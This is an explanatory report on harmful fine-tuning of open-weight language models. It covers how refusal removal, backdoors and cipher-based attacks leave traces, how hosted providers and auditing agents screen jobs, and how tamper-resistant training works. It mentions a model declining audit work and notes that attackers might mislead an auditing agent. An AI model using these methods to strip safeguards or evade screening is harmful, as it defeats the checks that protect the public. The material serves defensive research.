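# Who can act on signs of harmful fine-tuning once a model's weights are public

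## What fine-tuning leaves behind, and who can see it

A large language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn a prompt into a reply. Training adjusts the weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them. A model has *open weights* when anyone can download, run and modify it, as with Meta's Llama series, Alibaba's Qwen series and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

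Before releasing a chat model, developers usually train it to decline dangerous requests. This safety training changes the same weights that store the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so a person who can change the weights can undo it. *Harmful fine-tuning* is further training that removes a model's safeguards or teaches it harmful skills, whether or not anyone intended that. It leaves measurable traces, and researchers can now read some of them fairly well. But when the weights are public, a stranger can do this training on their own computer, so who can act on the traces depends on which ones leave that computer.

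### Fine-tuning, adapters and refusal removal

*Fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A law firm might use a few thousand annotated contracts. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) defines the task mathematically. Each example has a background instruction s, a user's message u and a desired reply a. Starting from weights θ, the trainer looks for a change Δθ that minimizes the sum of −log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ) over all the examples, which makes the desired replies as probable as possible. At each training step, the computer takes a few examples and calculates the *gradient*, a list with one entry per weight that gives the direction in which the error on those examples grows fastest. It then moves all the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

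Qi and colleagues distinguish two settings. With open weights, the trainer holds the model file and carries out every step of the fine-tuning. In *hosted fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains on its own servers, and the customer uses the resulting model without holding its weights.

Changing every weight of a large model takes expensive hardware. Low-rank adapters, usually LoRA, cut the cost. The trainer freezes the original weights and, for each large matrix, learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-32 correction takes 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% as many. The adapter is a small separate file. According to *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), people widely share such files through Hugging Face, a *model hub* (a public site that stores and distributes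 models).

*Refusal removal* is any change to the weights that stops a model from declining harmful requests. It includes direct edits, often called abliteration, that involve no training. A model can therefore lose its refusals even if no harmful dataset ever existed.

### Four places to look

A *signature* is a measurable trace that separates harmful from ordinary fine-tuning. It can appear in the training data, the gradients, the model's internal representations or the finished weights.

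The obvious first place to look for signs of harmful fine-tuning is the training data. A content filter, typically another model that grades text for harmfulness, will flag a dataset full of instructions for weapons. It does much worse when the text doesn't look harmful. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point to a gap between how harmful a text looks and how much training on it damages a model. Qi and colleagues had already shown that a dataset with no openly toxic content can undo safety training.

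Hu and colleagues use gradients to find training examples that would make a model less safe. Let g be the gradient for one training example, and let S measure how safely the model behaves, based on its tendency to begin its reply to a harmful prompt with a refusing word rather than a complying one. Training on the example moves the weights by −ηg, where η is a small step size, so S changes by roughly −η(g · ∇S). The example's score is g · ∇S, and a positive score means that training on the example lowers S. Scoring a whole dataset takes about as much compute as one training pass over it. In their tests, removing the high-scoring examples kept the share of harmful requests that succeeded below 6%.

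*Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies a related idea to models trained on insecure computer code, which can misbehave on subjects that have nothing to do with code. A filter for hateful text would find nothing in that code. The paper compares insecure examples with closely matched secure ones and finds that the gradients of the insecure ones are, on average, more similar to the gradients of the harmful outputs the model later produces. The comparison requires harmful outputs from an already fine-tuned model, so it is better suited to tracing damage to its source than to preventing it.

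Internal representations, or activations, are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) feeds a model 16 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as a question about building a bomb and one about building a birdhouse. The method averages the activations for each group, draws a line between the two averages, and measures how far apart the groups lie along it. The separation is typically about 4 to 8 standard deviations in models with intact safety training, and below 1.5 in several models whose safety training was removed. The test is weak on its own. When each model was classified using thresholds set on the others, 10 of 14 were classified correctly, and one modified model kept the separation intact while complying with 97% of harmful test requests.

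Activations can also reveal what a model learned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) runs the original model and its fine-tuned copy on random web text, averages the difference between their activations over the first five tokens (word pieces), and translates that difference into words. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks" and "investments". An AI agent given these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the two models. These traces probably come from overfitting to narrow datasets, so fine-tuning on broader data should leave weaker ones.

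In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, to break the difference into directions ordered by size. The largest directions correspond to newly learned behaviour, and finding them requires no training data. Some of their test models had backdoors, secret phrases that switch the safeguards off. By checking whether a model's activations lined up unusually with those directions, they flagged 93% to 100% of backdoor uses while wrongly flagging under 1% of ordinary text.

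It is sometimes possible to detect poisoning from the weights alone. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave OpenAI's Astra model the weights of small language models and no way to run them. In all 10 runs, Astra picked out a model that had been poisoned throughout training, but it picked out one poisoned by later fine-tuning in only 7. Fine-tuning is harder to detect because it makes only small changes to the clean model, spread over all the weights. Astra could often tell which model was suspicious, but not what that model did.

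### From release to use

Suppose a developer publishes a model with 8 billion parameters. Somebody downloads it, fine-tunes it on a dataset that nobody else sees, and uploads the result to a hub. The upload is a *derivative*, a model made by modifying a released one. A second person, who may never have spoken to the first, then compresses it by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This shrinks the file from about 16 gigabytes to 4, so a laptop can run it. The *repackaged copy* may be the one that most people download. A company then offers the model through a website, or people run it on their own machines.

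None of this is unusual. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* how open models are modified and redistributed in many stages, often across jurisdictions, with no central monitoring and no reliable way to stop people using the copies they already have. When they wrote, Hugging Face users were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. Repackaging also defeats the simplest identity check, a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file. Messenger points out that a hash matches only an exact copy, so any compression or change of format breaks the match.

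The table sets out what each party can see of a harmful fine-tune along this route, with hosted fine-tuning for comparison.

| Stage | Party | Training data | Gradients | Internal representations | Finished weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developer | Only in its own trial attacks | Only in its own trial attacks | Only in its own trial attacks | Only in its own trial attacks |
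| Hosted fine-tuning | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private fine-tuning | The trainer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private fine-tuning | Everyone else | No | No | No | No |
| Upload | Hub | Only if the uploader shares it | No | Yes, if it runs the model | Yes |
| Repackaging | Repackager | Only if the uploader shares it | No | Yes, if they run the model | Yes, and passes on a rounded version |
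| Use through a service | Service operator | Only if the uploader shares it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use through a service | Customer | No | No | No, only outputs | No |
| Use on one's own machine | Owner of the copy | Only if the uploader shares it | No | Yes | Yes |
| After upload | Authority | Only if the trainer kept it and hands it over | No | Yes, with a copy | Yes, with a copy |

Gradients are the hardest of these signs for outsiders to recover. Each gradient stays in the training computer's memory for one step, and then the next one overwrites it. Someone who later obtains the finished model can compute gradients for any text they have, but computing them for the trainer's examples requires the trainer's dataset, which hubs rarely have. The score that Hu and colleagues devised is therefore a tool for whoever runs the training, and a private trainer who wants a model without safeguards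 can simply choose not to compute it.

A trainer who hands over the finished model also hands over the evidence inside it. Open release helps here too, because the more sensitive methods compare a fine-tuned copy with its original, and an open model's original is public. Anyone who can run both models can also use *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the raw scores they give to each possible next token. It ranks the tokens whose scores changed most, as a guide to what the fine-tuning taught.

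An outsider who has a copy of a model and a trusted original can often tell whether the copy's refusals have been removed. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) combined one measure from the activations with one from the weights and detected 53 of 57 such models. The test also wrongly flagged 14% of harmless models, which is its *false positive rate*. On model families that he had left out when setting the threshold, the test caught 90% and wrongly flagged 11%. That is accurate enough for choosing which uploads to examine more closely. However, the test depends on the original being genuine, and it can't be run on a model that its maker never shares.

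### Three stages of defence

Researchers commonly sort defences by when they are used. Before release, a developer can change the safety training so that later tampering does less damage. During fine-tuning, whoever runs it can, for instance, mix in safety examples or drop suspicious ones. Afterwards, somebody can repair the model with further safety training or targeted edits to the weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) observes that defences during and after fine-tuning assume central control over the process, which a company has on its own servers but nobody has over open weights.

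The evidence on repair suggests that the main obstacle is who controls the model, rather than a lack of good repair methods. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% in models that had lost their refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Repairing at least this sort of damage takes little data, so a hosted provider can do it to every customer's model before anyone uses it. With open weights, whoever holds the damaged file decides whether to repair it, and a person who wanted the refusals gone will not. A hub could repair its own copy, but the uploader would still have the damaged one.

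*Antibody* (2026) first trains the model so that harmful examples affect it less, then gives less weight during fine-tuning to examples that look harmful. If a developer publishes the model, only the effect of the first step is included. Defences that train the model in advance to resist harmful fine-tuning are the only kind contained in the weights, though none that Hossain and colleagues tested withstood a full-strength attack.

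Different parties can therefore hope to achieve different things. *Prevention* means stopping people from making, obtaining or using a harmful model. *Deterrence* means discouraging them from making or spreading one because they expect someone to identify and penalise them. A provider that refuses to hand over a fine-tuned model prevents harm. A hub that finds a stripped derivative is too late to prevent its making, but it can keep some people from obtaining it, or delay them. It can also contribute to deterrence if someone can connect the upload with a person.

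### Losing safeguards by accident

One difficulty for deterrence is that people also strip safeguards without meaning to. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular, benign general-purpose datasets made both models more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than training on harmful examples did.

The effect persists. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With low-rank adapters, compliance was 2.4% after training on 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. The full fine-tuning run also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the training was rough and a careful practitioner would probably notice. The adapter run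 with 5,000 examples is more worrying because the score fell only to 65.3%, and little would have looked wrong.

Hossain and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the model averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks, even though they searched for the most damaging training settings. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) also reports the problem in models that take sound as input.

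*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations for this, including that safety training affects only the first few words of a reply, or only a sparse set of weights. Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still detects that a request is harmful, but its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal. Copying the safe model's final-layer activations into the damaged one restored 96.9% of its original leaning towards refusal. That would also explain why repair is so easy.

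Their results raise some doubt about gradient filtering. Guo and colleagues also picked out the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients looked least like those of harmful data, and fine-tuning on these still raised compliance to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Hu and colleagues got far better results, but they used a different score, and their procedure tests the fine-tuned model and filters again if it fails. That test may explain much of the improvement.

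Signs that a derivative has lost its safety training therefore don't show an outside examiner that anyone intended harm. They may not even show that someone removed the safety training. One model in Messenger's set, with an ordinary instruction-tuned label, had a separation of just 1.39 and complied with 95% of harmful test requests. The training data would often settle the question, but they are also what a private trainer can most easily withhold. The nearest substitute is to infer the subject of the training from the model's activations. An authority that wants to punish the model's maker needs to know what the maker intended, although a hub can keep a dangerous model out of circulation without knowing this.

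## Screening fine-tuning jobs on a provider's own servers

A provider that hosts fine-tuning can see everything that a private trainer could hide. *Surgery* (2026) concludes that this arrangement makes the provider wholly responsible for safety, and that harmful outputs may expose it to legal liability. Attacks can be very cheap. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an experiment in which ten harmful examples and 20 cents' worth of OpenAI's fine-tuning service overrode many of a model's safeguards.

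A thorough provider would check the customer, screen the dataset, watch the training run, test the finished model against the original, decide whether to release it, and monitor its use. OpenAI and Microsoft have published details of some of these steps, while others exist mainly in research papers.

### Checking the customer and the data

A provider can check a customer's identity before any training happens, when there is no signature of harmful fine-tuning to look for. The check attaches a name to the job, so that a refusal can have consequences. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), which govern a service for fine-tuning open models, require customers to keep their account details accurate and let the company suspend an account immediately for breaking its acceptable use policy. But an identity check can't reveal what a customer plans to do with a model, and it doesn't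 stop a respectable customer from stripping safeguards by accident.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for models of the GPT-4o generation, describes an automatic check of training data for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content. If the check finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails before training starts. Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job.

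OpenAI also blocks training files. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a file even though its public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. OpenAI gave two possible reasons for the rejection: too many examples that violate its usage policies, or an attempt to create a model whose outputs would violate them. Screening examples one at a time can miss the second problem, because examples that each look harmless can together train a harmful model.

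A provider can screen more effectively by measuring how each training example would affect the model. Hu and colleagues do this with a gradient score, while *DataShield* (2026) uses the model's internal representations. Much like Guo and colleagues, *DataShield* attributes accidental damage to the model becoming more compliant in general while still recognising harmful prompts. Its method therefore finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to compliance, at a layer that matters for safety, and measures how far the training examples shift along it. The provider can then identify examples that would weaken the safeguards before training on them, whatever the customer intended. No such score is a guarantee, as Guo and colleagues' test of gradient filtering showed.

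### Watching the training run

During training, the provider can monitor the gradients and activations at each step. Most research on this stage uses that access to weaken the influence of harmful examples rather than to assess the customer. *Antibody* takes this approach. Like *Surgery*, it assumes that the provider has one reference set of harmful requests paired with refusals and another of harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

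The set of compliant answers is hard to choose because it has to represent whatever an attacker might upload, which a provider can only guess. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) requires only the safe answers, which is an advantage because a provider knows how it wants its model to respond.

Weakening harmful examples also treats malicious and careless customers alike, and it remains possible when nobody can sort the dataset, as *Surgery* assumes. But a provider that protects the training run still needs to test the resulting model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested defences and attacks from different stages against each other under the same conditions. It found that a defence built for one stage rarely works against attacks from another, and that its success also depends on the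 model's architecture.

### Testing, releasing and monitoring the model

According to *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for developers, the company assesses every model fine-tuned on its servers in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. Each category has its own threshold for failed examples. If a model exceeds any threshold, OpenAI blocks it from deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the finished model and applies thresholds that customers can't change.

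These tests check a model's outputs for harm, so they catch a model that has come to comply with harmful requests in general. But if they use a standard set of questions, they can miss a model that misbehaves only in circumstances its maker knows about.

Comparing the finished model with the original shows what the customer's training changed, which neither the dataset nor the finished model can show alone. If the finished model answers 4% of harmful questions, the original may have answered 4% too, in which case the training did not change the rate. If the original refuses a question that the finished model answers, the training is the likely cause. The comparison also shows the combined effect of all the training examples, which no single example reveals. A provider can do this easily because it always has a trusted original and can put the same questions to both models. It can also compare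 their weights.

The provider then has to act on the test results, which are sometimes wrong. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another forum post, a customer fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini with the same data and settings that had previously produced a passing model, but the new model failed. A reply announced that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, so the fault was probably in the tests.

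A customer whose model fails evaluation can change the data and try again. OpenAI suggests using the failed categories to decide what to retrain, which helps honest customers but gives dishonest ones the same feedback. Microsoft keeps only the final verdict from its evaluations, deployable or not. This protects customers' data but leaves less evidence for recognising someone who keeps trying.

A provider can let customers use a fine-tuned model on its servers without giving them a copy. Microsoft, for example, doesn't let customers download models they fine-tune through its serverless service. It also applies content filters by default to all the OpenAI models in its Foundry service except Whisper, which transcribes speech. The filters check both prompts and responses, so they can catch harm that the earlier tests missed, if the harmful text is recognisable.

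Hosting also lets a provider withdraw a model. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of them. This is a routine retirement. A provider could also shut down a single harmful model on the day it discovered the problem, but nobody can do that to a model that someone else has downloaded to their own computer.

### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

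Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) report the most direct test of this kind of screening in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. They gave an AI agent access to the training dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asked it to rate the danger of the job from 0 to 10. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose Anthropic model that received instructions but no special training.

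The agent had six tools. It could read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, and put the same question to the original and fine-tuned models. It could run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful prompts, run a version tailored to what it had found in the data, and write and run Python code. In one audit, the agent worked out from three training examples that the customer was teaching the model a cipher, so it put an encoded harmful question to both models. The original model couldn't interpret the question, but the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher.

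Egler and colleagues made 13 test models through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight were malicious:

- two that complied with harmful requests when given a particular set of instructions
- two that exchanged harmful text in code
- one trained on insecure software, and another that had learned such behaviour behind a trigger phrase
- one whose dataset was 99% ordinary
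- one trained on lists of numbers produced by a misaligned model.

The five benign models were trained on Alpaca, HelpSteer (a public collection of helpful answers), data on proteins and disease, Kashmiri text, and insecure code written for teaching.

Content moderation was almost useless on these datasets. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the malicious ones, but it flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, an ordinary dataset, including a passage reflecting on death. When Egler and colleagues hid harmful examples among ordinary ones from HelpSteer, the tool flagged only ordinary ones.

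Each model was audited 20 times with each set of tools, which makes 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of benign ones per set. The table shows the share of those 160 audits in which the malicious model was detected, at three false positive rates.

| Tools available to the agent | 0% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
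| Training examples only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Examples, questions and tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Examples, questions, tailored benchmark and dataset summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| Examples, questions, tailored benchmark, dataset summary and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent had a detection rate of 56.2% at a false positive rate of 1%. With the full set of tools, it detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It did worst on the model trained on lists of numbers, which contained no visible hint of the attack.

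With 100 benign audits, a 1% false alarm rate means a single false alarm. Setting the threshold high enough to exclude that one audit cuts the detection rate from 56.2% to 6.2%. Detection at the 1% rate also swings as the agent gains tools. Adding the dataset summary lowers it from 47.7% to 4.2%, and then adding Python raises it to 56.2%. The tools themselves are unlikely to have such large effects, so these swings probably depend on how one or two benign audits happened to score. The agent with the tailored benchmark but no summary looks steadier, since it detected 45.3% of the malicious audits without any false alarms.

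The 100 benign audits also covered only five models. Even with 100 unrelated jobs, one false alarm would be statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 5%. A provider's customers bring far more varied data than five public datasets, so the rate in practice is unlikely to be exactly 1%.

Some of the alarms on benign models were reasonable. The model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were barely coherent. Egler and colleagues count such alarms as errors because the customer meant no harm, but a provider that also wants to catch accidental damage would find some of them useful.

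Detection also depends on which model acts as the auditor. When the agent could only read examples and question both models, replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenAI's o3 lowered detection from 20.3% to 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate. Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, refused to work with some of the material because of its safeguards. Sonnet 4 is now well over a year old, and a current model might do better. Egler and colleagues caution that attackers could still often evade the agent, and that a sophisticated attacker might learn to mislead it.

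Auditing the same job repeatedly improved detection. In one variant, ten agents audited each job, and another agent read their reports and investigated further before giving the final score. When agents could only examine the training examples and question the original and fine-tuned models, this arrangement detected 49.4% of malicious fine-tunes with no false positives, while a single agent detected 5.6%.

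### Ten thousand jobs

Suppose that a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 10 of them are malicious. At the study's headline rates, the agent would catch 5.6 of the malicious jobs on average and miss 4.4. It would also flag 1% of the 9,990 benign jobs, which is about 100. The provider's staff would have to examine roughly 106 flagged jobs, and only about one in 19 would be malicious, because there are 999 benign jobs for every malicious one.

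If human review takes two hours per flagged job at $100 an hour, the provider spends about $21,000, or roughly $3,750 for each malicious job it catches. Customers would have paid about $1.2 million for training at $120 per job, the average in the study, so review at this level looks affordable.

Egler and colleagues put the price of an audit at about $1, so 10,000 audits would cost about $10,000. That price is for an agent that can only read training examples and question both models. An agent with the full set of tools costs more per audit. At a 1% false positive rate, the cheaper agent would catch two of the ten malicious jobs and raise 100 false alarms.

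These sums are sensitive to the false positive rate. At 5%, the fully equipped agent would catch six of the ten malicious jobs and raise about 500 false alarms, and reviewing all the flagged jobs would cost around $101,000. A provider could instead spend at least $10 a job on computing, or $100,000 in total, to run the arrangement with ten agents and a final auditor, which would catch about five of the ten. If that arrangement still produced no false positives on real customers' jobs, the provider would need hardly any human review.

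One customer may submit several of the ten malicious jobs. If a customer submitted three, and each had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, the provider would catch at least one about 92% of the time. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since some attacks are much harder for the agent to detect than others. Checking who customers are is useful in practice mainly because it lets the provider suspend an account after the first catch and re-examine the customer's earlier jobs.

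### Where a refused customer goes

When a provider refuses to release a fine-tuned version of a closed model, the customer can't use it, because the provider holds the only copy of the modified weights. The customer also can't repeat the training on their own hardware, because they never had the original weights. Screening therefore keeps customers from obtaining any fine-tuned model it catches, though they might turn to an open model, usually a less capable one.

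OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never used the platform lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. Customers who want to keep fine-tuning will need another provider, and some will presumably move to open-weight models.

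People can also pay to fine-tune open models on a provider's servers. The Decoder describes Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab that fine-tunes open models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on its own computers. Tinker trains low-rank adapters, so several customers' jobs can share the same hardware. While a job runs, Thinking Machines Lab can see the same evidence that OpenAI or Microsoft would see.

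Thinking Machines Lab's written policy is looser than those of OpenAI and Microsoft, which describe tests that a model must pass before deployment. Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right "(but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' data and use, and accepts no liability to customers for the models they create. It may also let customers download the weights of certain open models, including their own modified versions. After a download, the company can no longer filter the model's outputs or withdraw it.

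In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab issued a separate policy for model weights that it releases itself. The *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who downloads the weights and covers modified versions. It forbids circumventing, disabling or removing the safeguards in order to do things the policy prohibits, although the wording is loose and could also forbid this for any purpose. The company can enforce the rule on its own servers by suspending the customer, but when someone breaks it with a downloaded copy, the company first has to find out.

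The strictest screening available can help keep a service like Tinker from being used to train harmful models, but the customers it refuses could still train them elsewhere. Suppose that Tinker ran the auditing agent on 10,000 jobs and turned away the five or six malicious customers it caught. Each of them could download the same Llama or Qwen model and run the same training on another machine, where nobody would inspect the data.

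The move takes money and skill, and how much depends on the model. Anyone with a good graphics card can train an adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters. The largest Qwen model on Tinker when The Decoder described the service has 235 billion parameters, and its weights alone take up about 470 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A refused customer would have to rent several high-end processors and know how to spread the training across them. Screening could delay such a customer, and might stop one who lacks the skill or the money.

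Screening works about as well on an open model as on a closed one when customers damage the model by accident. A law firm whose contract data has weakened a model's refusals has no reason to switch providers when told about it, and would probably be glad to have them repaired.

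## Training a model to resist or break under harmful fine-tuning

Once a refused customer moves to a private machine, the developer can influence what happens only through the weights it published. Several research groups have therefore tried to build a defense into the weights, so that harmful fine-tuning fails even though nobody is watching for signs of it.

Developers can try to train a model whose safeguards survive harmful fine-tuning. *Tamper resistance* is how well a model's safeguards withstand deliberate changes to its weights or internal activations. Developers can also try to train a *self-degrading model*, which loses general abilities under harmful fine-tuning. The attacker's fine-tuned model then no longer refuses dangerous requests, but it can't answer them competently.

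A defence of this kind only has to take a lot of computing power to beat. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an attacker who can change the weights freely but won't use a significant fraction of the computing power it took to train the model, because anyone with that much could train their own model without safeguards. Most of the results below come from the people who developed each method. Hossain and colleagues' independent tests were less encouraging, so the developers' own results are best read as the favourable case.

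### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues named the idea in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023). They worked with a BERT-style model, an older, smaller type of language model used mostly to classify text. They wanted it to stay good at identifying a person's profession from a biography but become hard to retrain to identify the person's gender.

During training, Henderson and colleagues' method simulates somebody fine-tuning the model for the unwanted task, then adjusts the starting weights so that the simulated attempt goes badly. This is a form of meta-learning, which means training a model according to how its later training will turn out. Meta-learning is normally used to find starting weights from which a model can learn many tasks quickly, but here the goal is starting weights from which it learns one task slowly.

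Their method aimed to push the attacker's loss, the error that the attacker is trying to reduce, as high as possible. This works poorly on large language models. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried it, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell back to a low level, so the defence would hardly have hindered an attacker who kept training.

### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues call their own method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer runs it before release:

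1. Add an ordinary safeguard to the model. It doesn't need to resist tampering yet.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy is, and calculate how the weights should change to make it safer.
4. Measure how well the original, unattacked model still handles ordinary text.
5. Update the original weights to improve both measurements, throw away the copy, and return to step 2 with a different attack.

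Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this cycle 750 times when the goal was to suppress dangerous knowledge, and 100 times when it was to preserve refusals. The method looks for the weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

The first part concerns safety after an attack. attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning run that starts from θ, and E is the average over runs drawn at random from a set the developer prepared. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model is safe, and D_TR is the dataset used to measure it. The second part concerns general ability. L_retain is low when the unattacked model still works well on D_retain, a dataset of harmless text. λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each part counts.

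L_retain is itself a sum of two terms, averaged over harmless texts x:

L_retain = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²]

L_LM is the usual next-token prediction loss, h_θ(x) is the vector of the model's internal activations on x, and θ₀ denotes the weights at the start of the procedure. The squared distance therefore penalizes any drift in how the model processes ordinary text.

In step 3, the developer needs to know how a small change in the starting weights θ would alter the result of 64 steps of training. Computing this exactly requires differentiating through all 64 steps. TAR approximates it by treating Δ, the total change the attack made to the weights, as a constant. The attacked weights are θ + Δ, so a small change in θ then changes them by the same amount, and TAR can use the gradient at the attacked weights as the gradient with respect to the original ones.

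To avoid the early explosion and recovery, TAR uses a different tamper-resistance loss for dangerous knowledge. It rewards entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. Entropy has a maximum, so training can't increase it indefinitely, and a model that has high entropy on virology after an attack is guessing. With this loss, the defence eventually held throughout the attacker's fine-tuning, not just at the start.

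Tamirisa and colleagues tested for dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to hazardous information, but not the hazardous information itself, and random guessing scores 25%. They attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 24 to 26 ways per subject, usually for 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as the attacks in training.

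| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Best rival after attack | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The scores after attack are averages, and for biosecurity the results varied widely between attacks. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the model at 30% or below, but six brought it back above 50%, and the most effective reached 68%. The defence was least reliable against attacks that differed from the ones in training. Tamirisa and colleagues show that a developer can patch particular weaknesses by adding more kinds of attack to the training, but this helps only before release.

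The last two columns show the loss of general knowledge, which averaged 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects. The biosecurity version lost 12.6 points, nearly as much as a similar Llama model lost when Guo and colleagues accidentally stripped it with a rough fine-tuning run. A developer competing on benchmark scores is unlikely to accept such a loss.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five kinds of attack, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model, and the model's conversation score on MT-Bench fell from 8.1 to 6.3. The settings may explain some of the difference, since the refusal version had fewer training cycles and gave safety much less weight. But refusals are probably also harder to protect, because a model that refuses already has the knowledge and only has to stop refusing, while a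 model that has lost its knowledge of a subject must first regain it.

### A network that generates attacks

TAR is slow because it simulates fine-tuning by actually running it. *AntiDote*, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, replaces this simulation with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network, which produces an attack in a single pass. The hypernetwork takes as input the activations that a harmful prompt causes in one layer of the language model and generates a low-rank adapter for that layer. Adding the adapter temporarily corrupts the model.

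The hypernetwork and the language model are trained in turn, each against the other. For every harmful prompt, the training data include a safe reply and a harmful one. Let D be the log-probability of the safe reply minus that of the harmful reply, both computed with the hostile adapter in place. In the first phase, the developer freezes the language model and trains the hypernetwork to make D as low as possible. In the second, the developer freezes the hypernetwork and trains the language model to raise D again. The two phases then repeat, so the language model trains against an updated hypernetwork in each cycle.

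The language model's safety loss is −log σ(D), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the corrupted model favours the safe reply with D = 2, the loss is about 0.13. If the hypernetwork finds an adapter that pushes D to −2, the loss rises to about 2.13, and training corrects the language model more strongly.

The full loss for the defending model is

L = L_safe + 0.8 · L_CE + 0.3 · L_KL

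L_safe is the safety loss just described. L_CE is the ordinary loss on good replies to harmless requests, and L_KL penalizes predictions that drift from the original model's. AntiDote computes L_CE and L_KL with the hostile adapter removed. Sanyal and colleagues argue that this separation is why the method reduces general ability so little, because the training signal for usefulness comes from a model that is not under attack.

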